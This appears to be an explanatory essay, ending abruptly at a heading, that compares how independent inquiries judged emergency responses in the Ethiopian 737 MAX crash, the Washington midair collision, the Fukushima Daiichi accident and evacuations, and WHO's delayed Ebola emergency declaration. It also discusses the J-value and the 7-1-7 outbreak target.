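The arrangement is based on the idea that a manufacturer understands its aircraft better than anyone else. It also depends on trust. In a talk covered by AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), Warren Randolph, the acting head of the NTSB's aviation safety office, argued that companies share more when they do not expect to be punished for it.

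Critics reply that the manufacturer is often also a defendant in lawsuits over the same crash. The research organisation RAND warned of this conflict of interest in *Safety in the Skies*, a study that the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, and recommended that the board use outside experts more. Keeping parties out of the analysis does not solve the whole problem, because the analysis can only use facts that someone has disclosed. Investigators might never know to ask for some facts, such as Boeing's simulator test. Passengers' families cannot be parties, so nobody in the working groups represents the passengers who died.

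The NTSB can punish a party to an investigation that breaks the rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight, because a Boeing executive had discussed the case with reporters. Boeing kept its status as a party, which suggests that it is hard for the board to investigate without the manufacturer's help.

### A dispute between independent boards

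Ethiopia's investigators published their final report on flight 302 in December 2022, almost four years after the crash. They blamed the faulty sensor and MCAS. The NTSB, which had taken part on behalf of the United States, agreed about MCAS but complained that the investigators had said far too little about the crew. It argued that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft if they had managed its speed and followed the procedures then available. France's investigating board, the BEA, which had helped read the flight recorders, also thought the report neglected the crew's performance.

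The boards also disagreed about why the sensor failed. Ethiopia blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB found that something had struck the sensor, most likely a bird. Under Annex 13, a country that comments on a draft report can have its comments attached to the final report if the investigators do not adopt them. The NTSB said the Ethiopians had instead linked to an outdated version of its comments. The NTSB and the French board each published their comments separately.

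These bodies were all formally accident investigators, not regulators, but each belonged to a country with something at stake. The Ethiopian state owns Ethiopian Airlines, which trained the crew. The United States had designed and certified the aircraft, and Boeing's experts advised the American team. France had less at stake, although a French company makes the MAX's engines jointly with General Electric, so the French board's agreement with the NTSB about the crew deserves some weight. That agreement doesn't weaken the case against MCAS, on which all three boards agreed. Because no board could suppress the others' comments, the disagreement is public and readers can compare the arguments.

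### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. This time the question was whether the FAA had responded to years of warnings before the accident.

In March 2025 the NTSB reported that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had the records but had not acted on the pattern.

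Reviewers need to allow for hindsight. The airport handled about 944,000 airline flights over the same period, and a helicopter can pass safely within a mile of a jet if both pilots can see each other. An analyst looking at 15,214 records might reasonably have found most of them unremarkable, but the 85 closest cases were few enough for someone to examine individually.

In January 2026, the NTSB concluded that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. It also criticised the heavy reliance on visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by watching for them. The helicopter's crew had failed to use this method effectively.

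The FAA's response after the collision was much stronger. It restricted helicopters near the airport and cut arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised the limit to 30 in January 2026 after a safety assessment and an increase in tower staff. In May 2026 it said it had stopped using visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes near congested airports. The agency sensibly began with a broad restriction and partly relaxed it once it knew more.

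Congress also asked the National Academies for a review, published on 18 November 2026. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reports that the reviewers concluded the FAA and the Army had done too little to identify and address recurring collision risks before the disaster, and that some weaknesses persisted nearly two years later. They made 25 recommendations, including spreading flights more evenly through each hour and speeding up work on collision-avoidance systems for helicopters. They also advised Congress to require a public assessment of the airport's safety and capacity before allowing more flights there.

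## Fukushima: one emergency response judged by several inquiries

Nuclear power has no equivalent of Annex 13, so no treaty specifies who should investigate a serious accident or judge the response to it. After three reactors melted down at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, at least five bodies did so, often examining the same decisions.

The accident began on 11 March, when an earthquake cut the station off from the grid and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Without power, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) could not keep the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 cool. The government declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03 and ordered the nearest residents to leave that night. Over the next four days, hydrogen explosions wrecked several reactor buildings, and the government widened the evacuation zone to a radius of 20 km.

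### The five reviewers

TEPCO reviewed itself through an in-house investigation committee, and a verification committee of outside experts commented on the conclusions. The company described both committees in its *Release of the Fukushima Nuclear Accidents Investigation Report* (2012), where it called itself the main party involved. The in-house committee had interviewed more than 250 employees by the time of its interim report, the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*, but high radiation kept it out of most of the plant.

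The Cabinet set up a second inquiry in May 2011, while Naoto Kan, who had led the response, was still prime minister. Its chair, Yotaro Hatamura, was an engineer known for studying failures. It could not compel testimony, but it interviewed 772 people, including mayors and residents, according to its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2012).

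Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed a law that September to create its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). Its mandate expressly included the emergency response, and it could ask the Diet to demand documents on its behalf. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* lists the commission's ten members, who included two doctors, two lawyers, a seismologist, a journalist and a local resident. They held 900 hours of hearings and interviewed 1,167 people, according to Copeland Borough Council (2012), an English local authority.

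The Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, a new think tank, ran a private inquiry with no official powers. TEPCO's executives declined to be interviewed for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took the longest, publishing its report in 2015 after work by experts from more than 40 countries. It relied on Japan's cooperation and aimed to draw lessons for every country with reactors. One annex, *Comparative Analysis of Remediation Strategies and Experience after the Fukushima Daiichi and Chernobyl Accidents*, deals only with the clean-up.

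| Reviewer | Who set it up | Main verdict |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | The company | The tsunami exceeded anything it could have foreseen, and staff did what they could |
| Government committee | The Cabinet | Preparation was poor, some work at the plant was inappropriate, and the prime minister's office interfered too much |
| NAIIC | The Diet | The accident was "manmade", and emergency management failed at TEPCO, the regulator and the prime minister's office |
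| Private foundation | A think tank | The prime minister micromanaged, but was right to insist that TEPCO stay at the plant |
| IAEA | Its director general | Japan had assumed that such an accident could not happen, and had left emergency roles unclear |

### The delay in venting Unit 1

As pressure rose in the containment vessel around Unit 1's reactor, TEPCO had to vent steam before the vessel broke, although the steam would carry radioactive material. The government approved the venting at about 01:30 on 12 March, but workers did not manage it until about 14:30. The building exploded at 15:36.

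TEPCO gave practical reasons for the delay in venting. The valves normally ran on electricity and compressed air, so staff had to find a way to open them without either, in darkness and high radiation. The company also waited for confirmation that residents of the nearest town had left. Ministers in Tokyo knew little of this and began to suspect that TEPCO was stalling. Kan flew to the plant early that morning, partly to press for the venting in person.

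The government committee concluded that his visit apparently did not affect the venting, but questioned whether he should have left his office for so long when he could have sent someone else. NAIIC was more critical, finding that the visit took up plant staff's time and attention and confused the chain of command. The two findings are compatible, since the visit could have distracted staff without delaying the venting.

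Workers seem to have spent most of the thirteen hours on a job that nobody had rehearsed. TEPCO's emergency procedures assumed that the control room would have power, so the workers who went into the reactor building had to improvise. The delay therefore reflects more on the people who had approved those procedures years earlier than on the workers.

### The seawater order

On the evening of 12 March, with fresh water running out at Unit 1, the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, ordered TEPCO to inject seawater. The prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked whether this could restart the nuclear chain reaction. The head of the Nuclear Safety Commission, Haruki Madarame, did not rule it out, and Kan told officials to look into it further. A senior TEPCO adviser at the meeting, Ichiro Takekuro, then phoned the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, and strongly urged him to suspend the injection while the prime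 minister's office considered the matter.

Yoshida pretended to comply. He gave an order to stop over the video link to headquarters, but he had already told his staff to ignore it. In May 2011 TEPCO announced that the injection had stopped for 55 minutes, then said a few days later that it had never stopped.

Kan's question was reasonable for someone without technical training. The government committee put more blame on the specialists in the room, none of whom gave him an appropriate answer, and on TEPCO's managers for asking for a halt with so little thought. It recommended that the operator make such decisions and that the government step in only if the operator's response was inadequate. NAIIC thought that TEPCO's headquarters, which was supposed to support the plant, had instead passed on the wishes of the prime minister's office. TEPCO complained that the government had caused confusion.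 The three accounts describe much the same events, but TEPCO's includes less about why its own people gave in so easily.

An hour without cooling could have badly damaged an overheating reactor, so stopping the cooling required a much better reason than an unanswered question. TEPCO later found that some of the water from its fire engines had flowed into other parts of the plant, which makes the physical effect of any halt uncertain. But nobody knew that on 12 March, so the finding does not excuse the request.

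### The prime minister's role

Kan's first important delay came before either of these disputes. Kaieda and officials from the nuclear regulator, NISA, asked him at about 17:42 on 11 March to declare an emergency. The officials could not answer his questions about the reactors and the law, and he left for a scheduled meeting of party leaders. He approved the declaration soon after returning, and the government issued it 81 minutes after the request. The government committee said Kan should have declared the emergency before seeking details.

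The committee also explained why Kan had so little information. Ministers and advisers made many decisions on the fifth floor of his office, away from the crisis centre in the basement. The regulator's emergency centre was in another building, where hardly anyone knew that TEPCO had a live video link to the plant. Nobody there thought of installing a terminal or sending someone to TEPCO's headquarters. Either step would have been easy and might have made the visit to the plant unnecessary.

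The reviewers disagreed most about the early hours of 15 March. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned ministers about moving staff out of the plant, and they understood him to mean all staff. Kan went to TEPCO's headquarters and told its executives that they could not abandon the reactors. TEPCO said it had always meant to leave enough people to deal with the accident. The private foundation accepted the ministers' version and credited Kan with keeping TEPCO at the plant. NAIIC, which had questioned both sides, found no evidence that the company had decided on a full withdrawal and would not credit Kan with preventing one.

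### A comparison with a second plant

Some of the government committee's best evidence came from Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant about 12 km south that the same tsunami hit.

At Daiichi's Unit 3, staff shut down a cooling system by hand before they had another way to inject water, and the reactor then went without water for more than six hours. At Daini, staff generally checked that a replacement worked before switching to it. At Daiichi's Unit 2, staff could not control the cooling system that was running, and it drew on a pool of water that was gradually heating up. The committee thought staff should have monitored the pool and prepared fire engines while the system still worked, but they did not begin monitoring until about 04:30 on 14 March. Staff at Daini had watched the same kinds of readings and lowered the reactor pressure in stages.

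Daini still had outside power, and the committee acknowledged that its staff worked in better conditions, but it still judged the response at Daiichi inappropriate. Comparing the two plants partly guards against hindsight, because the people at Daini did not know how events would end either. The comparison is more convincing for Unit 3, where the lesson was to have a replacement ready before turning anything off. Daini is a less fair standard for Unit 2, where monitoring the pool depended on instruments that had lost power.

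### What TEPCO later conceded

TEPCO's June 2012 report largely defended the company. That October, an internal reform group acknowledged that TEPCO could have prepared better for a severe accident. It said the company had feared that admitting the need for stronger measures would alarm the public and encourage lawsuits.

In 2016 TEPCO also conceded that it had avoided the word "meltdown" in public for two months after the accident. Its own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the core, and within days it had estimates well above that. An outside panel appointed by TEPCO found that Shimizu had told a colleague not to use the word. The panel supposed that the prime minister's office had asked for this, but it had not interviewed Kan or his chief spokesman, who both denied it.

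Officials had made it harder to speak openly about the accident. On 12 March, a NISA official announced that Unit 1's core might be melting. The prime minister's office objected that nobody had told it first, and NISA began to clear its announcements in advance. TEPCO did the same from 13 March, which delayed its press statements. At a press conference on 14 March, one NISA official acknowledged that the core might be melting and a colleague contradicted him. The government committee called the colleague's denial extremely inappropriate, because residents and emergency workers were desperate for information.

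### How much independence explains

TEPCO was the least independent reviewer. It judged itself more leniently than the other inquiries did, and made its fullest admissions only after several years and outside pressure. Among the other inquiries, the verdicts did not consistently reflect how independent each one was. The Cabinet had appointed the government committee, yet the committee criticised the prime minister's visit, his delay in declaring an emergency and his office's interference.

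Access to witnesses explains the dispute over the withdrawal better than independence does. The private foundation was independent of both the government and TEPCO, but it heard from the politicians and not from the company's executives. NAIIC could question both groups, so its finding deserves more weight.

The inquiries' mandates also affected their judgments. NAIIC had to look for causes as well as judge the response, and beSpacific's *Report* quotes its conclusion that the root causes lay in organisations and regulation rather than in any individual's competence. That may be right about the accident, but it doesn't show whether particular people made good decisions on the night. The IAEA, writing for many governments, had even less reason to dwell on individuals.

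Other disagreements came from missing evidence. NAIIC suggested that the earthquake might have damaged pipes in Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, whereas TEPCO blamed the tsunami. In 2012 nobody could inspect the reactor closely enough to check. The IAEA, with three more years of evidence, found no sign that the earthquake had disabled the main safety systems. Outside readers also had to wait until 2014 for the government to release Yoshida's testimony to its committee.

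### The widening evacuation

The evacuation zone grew as follows.

| Date and time | Order |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23 | People within 3 km of Daiichi must leave |
| 12 March, 05:44 | The zone grows to 10 km |
| 12 March, 17:39 | People within 10 km of Daini must leave |
| 12 March, 18:25 | The zone around Daiichi grows to 20 km |
| 15 March | People between 20 and 30 km from Daiichi must stay indoors |
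| 22 April | People elsewhere who might receive 20 millisieverts in a year must leave within a month |

A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose, and people typically receive two or three a year from natural sources. The earlier orders covered circular areas around the plants because officials had too few measurements to base the orders on measured doses.

*Evacuation after a nuclear accident*, a review of three major accidents, found that Japan's emergency plans had covered only the area within 8 to 10 km of the plant, which was smaller than the area evacuated. NAIIC reported that some residents had to move several times and that some went to places with high radiation, which it blamed on years of neglect by regulators and earlier governments. The IAEA also faulted Japan's plan to base evacuations on computer predictions of dose, which the accident made unavailable. International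 guidance favours acting on conditions at the plant.

The government committee disagreed that predictions from the computer system SPEEDI were useless. SPEEDI had lost its data on how much radioactive material was escaping, but it could still predict where the wind would carry a given amount. The committee thought these predictions could have helped towns choose when and in which direction to leave.

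It also criticised the evacuation order around Daini. Officials had just seen Unit 1 explode at Daiichi and feared the same at Daini, but they had not checked Daini's reactors, which were fairly stable. The mistake had little practical effect because, within an hour, the 20 km evacuation zone around Daiichi covered nearly all of the same area.

### Deaths among the people who left

The worst failure was the evacuation of hospitals. At Futaba Hospital, which had many bedridden patients, rescuers arrived very late and took some of the patients to a distant school gymnasium. The government committee blamed poor coordination within the prefecture's emergency centre and weak communications by the Self-Defense Forces. The evacuation zone also contained four of the six hospitals that were supposed to treat radiation casualties.

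About 60 people died during the evacuations in March 2011, and another 1,867 had died from their effects by 2015, according to an article in Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of nuclear power. The second figure is close to Japan's official count of disaster-related deaths in Fukushima Prefecture. Local panels certify those deaths so that families can receive condolence payments, and some of those who died had fled the earthquake or tsunami rather than radiation. The number is therefore a rough guide to the harm the evacuations did.

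The harm that the evacuation prevented is harder to estimate. In an assessment first reported in 2013, the United Nations' radiation committee, UNSCEAR, estimated that evacuation had spared adults in the 20 km zone doses of up to about 50 mSv, and infants much larger doses to the thyroid. If all 111,000 people whom the government moved had avoided the full 50 mSv, the evacuation would have prevented about 550 deaths at the risk that Third World Resurgence uses, a 10% chance of fatal cancer per 1,000 mSv. Many experts use about half that risk. Most evacuees would have received less than 50 mSv in the first year had they stayed, but this calculation also leaves out the exposure that relocation spared them in later years.

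Death counts are a crude measure here because many of the evacuation's victims were old and frail, while a cancer might kill a young person decades later. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than...* (2015) instead compared days of life lost. It covered 191 residents and 184 staff of three nursing homes that had evacuated voluntarily on 22 March.

The hurried move shortened the residents' lives by an estimated total of about 11,000 days, or 58 days each. If everyone had stayed and received 100 mSv, radiation would have shortened the lives of residents and staff by about 5,800 days in total. If they had left on 20 June after careful preparation, the radiation before the move would have shortened their lives by only 27 days in total.

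The best choice for these homes was probably to wait and prepare, but they could wait only if food, medicine and staff kept arriving. Deliveries became scarce in the area where the government had told people to stay indoors. Before blaming the homes' managers for leaving, a reviewer should therefore ask whether officials could have supplied the homes.

Evacuees' health suffered in other ways. JAIF, a nuclear industry association, described a study in which the increase in diabetes after the disaster shortened life expectancy among people in their forties to seventies about thirty times as much as cancer from radiation did, even though the researchers chose methods that would overstate the cancer risk.

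### The J-value

In 2017, British researchers assessed whether relocation had been worth its cost. They used the J-value (J for judgement), which Philip Thomas of the University of Bristol developed with colleagues. It is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that would be reasonable to spend on the extra life expectancy it brings. A measure with a J-value above 1 costs too much for that benefit.

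The method assumes that people value both income and years of life. It finds the yearly payment at which the loss of income exactly cancels the benefit of living longer. Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, derive a formula that can be written as

J = (1 − ε) × (c ÷ G) × (X ÷ δX)

where c is the measure's cost per person per year, G is average yearly income per person, X is the average remaining life expectancy and δX is the life expectancy gained. The term ε measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Thomas and Waddington put it at 0.91.

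One example is an invented chemical plant near a British town of 10,000 people. A protection system would cost each resident £33.90 a year and lengthen the average life by 2.75 days. Average income is £29,008, and remaining life expectancy is 41.64 years, about 5,500 times the gain. J is 0.09 × (33.90 ÷ 29,008) × 5,500, or 0.58, so the system is worth buying.

In a PolicyBristol (2017) article, Thomas put the gain in average life expectancy from the Fukushima evacuation at less than three months. In *J-value Guidance on Radiation Risk for Government, Media and Public*, Thomas gives a gain of about three months for the worst-affected people, which suggests that most would have gained less.

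Even gaining the full three months of life would not justify unlimited spending. Japan's average income in 2011 was about ¥4 million per person. If people pay for the measure over the rest of their lives and interest is ignored, the most worth spending per person is G × δX ÷ (1 − ε), or ¥4 million × 0.25 ÷ 0.09. This comes to about ¥11 million, or ¥44 million per year of life gained.

A separate study by the economist Oka found that most of Japan's measures against radiation after the accident cost more than ¥100 million per year of life saved, and some cost as much as ¥1 billion. These measures included food standards, decontamination and relocation. If relocation cost ¥100 million per year of life saved, saving three months of life would cost ¥25 million per person and J would be about 2.3. At ¥1 billion, J would be about 23. Adding interest would raise both figures.

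Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, reached the same broad conclusion from their own, more detailed data. They found no support for the long-term relocation of 160,000 people after Fukushima. At Chernobyl, they could justify relocation for 26% to 62% of the roughly 115,000 people whom the Soviet authorities moved in 1986, but not for the 220,000 who moved after 1990. The University of Bristol explained that the method supported relocation at Chernobyl when people would otherwise have lost at least nine months of life expectancy, about three times the highest loss at Fukushima.

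### Objections to the J-value

The result is less objective than claimed, because J depends heavily on ε. If ε were 0.96 instead of 0.91, J would fall from 2.3 to 1 and relocation would break even. If ε were 0.80, J would rise to 5. The higher estimate based on ¥1 billion per life-year would stay above 1 for any plausible ε.

Michael Spackman wrote an early critical review of the method, which Britain's nuclear regulator published (ONR, 2009). According to the regulator's website, he considered the method "too simplistic" to compete with established ways of valuing the risk of death. ONR also published a reply, which argued that J is only a measurement and that officials who go against it should explain why. That seems a sensible way to use J.

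Two other critics, Michael Jones-Lee and Susan Chilton, objected that the method can treat very different risks as equal if they reduce life expectancy by the same amount. For example, halving a 40-year-old's risk of dying at 80 adds about six times as much life expectancy as halving the risk of dying this year, but many people would rather be safer now. Thomas and Waddington answered that removing the later risk would cost much more because it is much larger. That is a fair point about cost, but it doesn't explain why people should value each day of life expectancy equally, whenever the danger comes.

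The basic formula also has no term for fear, the break-up of towns or people's wish to decide for themselves whether to stay, all of which mattered a great deal at Fukushima. Thomas and Waddington point to an extended version that includes environmental and economic damage. Some omissions make relocation look better than it was. If a move kills frail people, reviewers should subtract their lost days from δX. For the nursing homes, this would have made δX negative, so the hurried move could not have justified any spending.

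WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, argues that the evacuations were necessary and that the resulting deaths belong in the accident's toll. The pro-nuclear Generation Atomic's *For The First Time, World Learns Truth About Risk Of Nuclear* (2020) calls the evacuations unnecessary. It is reasonable to count the deaths as a consequence of the accident, but doing so does not show that evacuating was better than staying.

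### Leaving for days and leaving for years

The 2017 finding concerns long-term or permanent moves, so it is little help in judging whether officials should have evacuated the 20 km zone on 12 March. Unit 1 had just exploded, and they did not know how much radioactive material would escape. On 22 March, Kan was still worried enough to ask the head of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission for a worst-case scenario. It involved moving people from as far as 170 km away, though its author considered it unlikely. Officials could not have relied on this scenario on 12 March, but it shows that informed people still thought a much larger release possible ten days later.

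The evacuation orders of 12 March were proportionate for most healthy people, because a short evacuation does them little harm and cannot be done in time once a large release has begun. But the danger of moving hospital patients was obvious even then, and officials should have kept them where they were, with staff and supplies, until proper transport and a receiving hospital were ready.

In *Fukushima evacuations were not worth the money, study says* (The Japan Times, 2016), Thomas said that nobody should have had to relocate, but added that this was "with hindsight" and that his team did not blame the authorities. The article also states that Japan overreacted by relocating 160,000 people, but by PolicyBristol's figures, the government moved about 110,000 and another 50,000 left by choice.

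The objection that critics are judging with hindsight is weaker for the years that followed. About 85,000 people had still not returned after four and a half years, by which time officials had detailed measurements and knew about the deaths among evacuees. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the government did not lift the last evacuation orders outside the most restricted areas until March 2020. Some of those places had serious contamination, and many residents did not want to go back. But keeping an order in force for another year was a new decision, and reviewers can judge it by the evidence available that year. The 2012 inquiries reported too early to judge these later decisions.

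## Ebola in West Africa: judging delay when resources are short

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August 2014, four and a half months after its first public report of the outbreak. The epidemic infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. WHO and the three governments were short of money, staff and reliable information, so a reviewer has to work out how much of the delay those shortages explain.

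### From the first case to the declaration

The first known patient was an 18-month-old boy in a Guinean village of 31 households, according to WHO's *Origins of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* (2015). WHO staff and Guinean officials identified him only in later research. The dates below come mainly from that account, the background paper *2014-2016 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* and a timeline published by Limn.

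| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2013 | The boy falls ill |
| 24 January 2014 | District health officials receive an alert after several more deaths |
| 13 March | Guinea's health ministry issues an alert |
| 21 March | Laboratory tests identify Ebola |
| 23 March | WHO publishes its first report, after Guinea's notification |
| 17 April | WHO grades the outbreak a Level 2 emergency |
| 14 May | WHO reports that the outbreak seems to be slowing down |
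| 20 June | Médecins Sans Frontières says the outbreak is out of control |
| 8 August | WHO declares an international emergency |

By 22 March Guinea had reported 49 cases and 29 deaths, and officials were investigating suspected cases in the capital (Infection Control Today, 2014). The virus had also reached Liberia and Sierra Leone, but nobody there had detected it yet (WHO, *Factors that contributed to undetected spread of the Ebola virus*, 2015).

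The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) set up clinics in Guinea in March and soon warned that this outbreak was unusual. According to Time magazine's timeline, WHO dismissed those warnings in April. Reported cases then fell, and WHO withdrew its international team in May. On 20 June MSF's director of operations, Bart Janssens, said that the outbreak was "totally out of control" and that MSF had reached the limit of what it could do (Dilorenzo 2014, *Doctors Without Borders*). WHO did not declare an international emergency until 49 days later, when nearly 1,000 people had died.

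### What the two panels concluded

WHO's Executive Board asked for an outside assessment in January 2015, during the outbreak. Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, chaired the six-member panel. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) concluded that there had been "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. Experienced WHO staff at headquarters and in Africa had sent warnings about how serious the outbreak was. The panel found that either the warnings had not reached senior leaders or the leaders had not seen their significance.

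Those two possibilities call for different remedies. If the warnings never arrived, WHO needed better reporting lines, and if they did, its leaders misjudged them. In an interim report that May, the panel had called it "still unclear" why warnings between May and July failed, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). The panel had full access to WHO's internal documents, so it could probably have settled the question for at least some of the messages.

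Harvard University's Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine convened a second panel of 19 members, which published its findings in The Lancet in November 2015. In LSHTM's *Independent panel of global experts calls for critical reforms* (2015), Ashish Jha, one of the panel's chairs, called WHO's delay in sounding the alarm the "most egregious failure" and said people at WHO knew by spring that the outbreak was getting out of control. The panel also criticised WHO for withdrawing its team too soon and for failing to mobilise help from other countries. Splinter's *Before you pile on WHO for failing to curb Ebola* quotes the panel's view that these were failures of "both technical judgment and political leadership".

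### Decisions and shortages

Both panels thought WHO's leaders had let politics influence them. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel pointed to concerns about challenging governments and about the affected countries' trade, and to earlier criticism of WHO for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza. The NZ Herald reported that the Harvard and London panel had seen internal memos showing the same fears. WHO's leaders also failed to bring in the UN's humanitarian agencies in the spring or early summer, when those agencies could have supplied money and staff.

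WHO was also short of resources. Less than a quarter of its budget came from its member states' fixed contributions, and donors restricted the use of most of the rest. It had no core fund for emergencies. After budget cuts between 2011 and 2013, its outbreak and emergency team for the whole African region had fewer than ten people. *Toward a Common Secure Future* (Gostin, Tomori and colleagues, 2016) adds that WHO had cut nearly two-thirds of its emergency response unit. During the Ebola outbreak, WHO was also dealing with polio, bird flu and Middle East respiratory syndrome, and the UN was dealing with crises in Syria, Iraq, South Sudan and the Central African Republic.

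Information from the three countries was poor. Families hid sick relatives, governments at first denied the extent of the outbreak, and organisations used conflicting definitions of a case and would not always share their data. The International Health Regulations required all of WHO's member states to be able to detect and report outbreaks. Countries assessed their own compliance, and by November 2014 only 64 of 193 said they met the requirements.

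These shortages explain the weak response on the ground much better than they explain the late declaration. A declaration takes a meeting of experts and a decision by WHO's Director-General, which a small organisation can manage. Having too few staff was a reason to declare sooner, since a declaration is WHO's main way of asking the rest of the world for help. Poor data is a better excuse for the delay, but only until WHO had good reason to distrust the data.

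Declaring an emergency also had drawbacks. More than 40 countries imposed travel or trade measures that went beyond WHO's advice, which harmed the three economies and made it harder to bring in staff and supplies. WHO's leaders were right to consider this. But the regulations had no level of alert between an ordinary outbreak and a full international emergency, and the panel suggested adding one. Even without it, WHO could have kept its team in place or asked the humanitarian agencies for help.

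The case for waiting was strongest in April and early May, because earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and reported cases were falling. But a fall in reported cases is weak evidence of a real decline when families are hiding the sick. On 17 April WHO thought Guinea would probably need another two to four months of intensive work, so withdrawing the team in May is hard to justify. The delay in the seven weeks after 20 June is even harder to defend, because an organisation running clinics in the area had publicly said it could not cope.

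It is uncertain how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved. Roughly nine in ten of the deaths came after the declaration on 8 August, so it did not bring the epidemic under control by itself. The UN set up a special mission in September, but people in the affected countries told the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel that the mission took two months to become established. Because help arrives slowly, officials have to ask for it while the evidence is still incomplete.

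WHO's "no regrets" policy could have made this easier. Under the policy, WHO sends a set level of staff and money at the start of an emergency, and nobody takes the blame if less would have been enough. This protects officials from the kind of criticism that followed the H1N1 declaration. The panel wanted WHO's regional directors and country representatives to understand the policy and fully support it.

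### How independent the panels were

WHO's Director-General appointed the first panel, although her own decisions were among those under review. The panel was otherwise well placed, since its terms of reference covered the timeliness, appropriateness and scale of WHO's actions. Its members visited the three countries and could read confidential documents if they signed non-disclosure agreements. Stocking described the work as a learning exercise and told reporters, "We didn't go into it saying, 'We must blame somebody,'" as CTV News reported. That may partly explain why the panel attributed responsibility to an "organizational culture" and did not trace individual warnings to the people who received them.

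WHO did not appoint the Harvard and London panel, but some of the panel's members had interests too. One was Sophie Delaunay of MSF, which had published a critical account in March 2015 based on interviews with its own staff. Medical Xpress' *MSF and WHO trade blame over slow global Ebola response* (2015) describes the public quarrel that followed. Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015) says that members worked independently of the organisations they belonged to. The two reviews were also linked through Julio Frenk, then dean of Harvard's school of public health, who took part in the decision to start the Harvard review and sat on WHO's panel.

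The two panels judged the delay similarly but differed more on who should declare the next emergency. WHO's panel would have left the decision with the Director-General, with expert advice earlier. The Harvard and London panel wanted to give it to a standing committee protected from political pressure. The Director-General had appointed the members of WHO's panel, who might have found it awkward to propose taking away one of her main powers, but there is also a reasonable argument for making one person answerable for the decision.

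*The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, a later review, notes that four panels all considered WHO's slowness a significant factor. The panels drew on some of the same people and much of the same evidence, so their agreement is slightly less impressive than it sounds. Gostin compared the four with colleagues including Stocking, Frenk and Jha.

### The 7-1-7 target

WHO's panel called the delay unjustifiable but did not say how long a delay would have been justifiable. In July 2021 public health researchers proposed a general standard, the 7-1-7 target, which allows 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to notify the authorities and 7 days to complete the early response. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) defines the three periods as follows.

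| Clock | Starts | Stops | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | When the outbreak emerges | When any source or system first records it | 7 days |
| Notification | At that first record | When a public health authority responsible for action first receives a report | 1 day |
| Early response | At that report | When responders have completed all the applicable early actions | 7 days |

For a disease new to the area, emergence is the day the first patient, or the first case linked to the outbreak, first had symptoms. For a disease that is always present, it is the day cases rose above the usual level by an amount chosen in advance. For other events, such as a chemical poisoning, it is the day the event first met the country's criteria for reporting.

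The early response consists of seven actions:

- Begin an investigation or send a team.
- Analyse who is affected and how severely, and make a first assessment of the risk.
- Confirm the cause in a laboratory.
- Begin appropriate treatment and infection control in health facilities.
- Begin appropriate measures in the affected communities.
- Begin appropriate public communication and work with those communities.
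- Set up a way of coordinating the response.

Four of the seven only require responders to begin something, so an outbreak can meet the target long before it is under control.

### Guinea's outbreak on the three clocks

Ebola was new to the area, so detection time runs from the boy's first symptoms on 26 December. If the alert of 24 January was the first record, detection took 29 days. The next step depends on which authority was responsible for acting, so the table shows results for both the district health office, which received the alert, and the national ministry, assuming the ministry first heard on the day it issued its own alert.

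| Interval | District responsible | Ministry responsible | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 29 days | 29 days | 7 days |
| Notification | 0 days | 48 days | 1 day |
| Notification to laboratory confirmation | 56 days | 8 days | 7 days |

On either reading, the total is 85 days and Guinea misses the full target. On the first reading, reporting was immediate and the response was very slow. On the second, the main failure was in reporting, and the laboratory result missed the deadline by a day. The two readings would give a reviewer opposite answers about whether to spend money on laboratories or on reporting.

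Laboratory confirmation is only one of the seven actions. WHO's report of 23 March describes teams going out to find cases and trace their contacts, so a lenient reviewer might count the actions as complete in late March. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found serious gaps in work with local communities in the early months, so a stricter reviewer might not count them as complete until August.

Bochner and colleagues accept that the target covers only the early part of a response, and none of the seven actions is an international declaration. So the target would have exposed Guinea's slow detection but not WHO's delay from March to August, which both panels criticised severely.

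### Results so far

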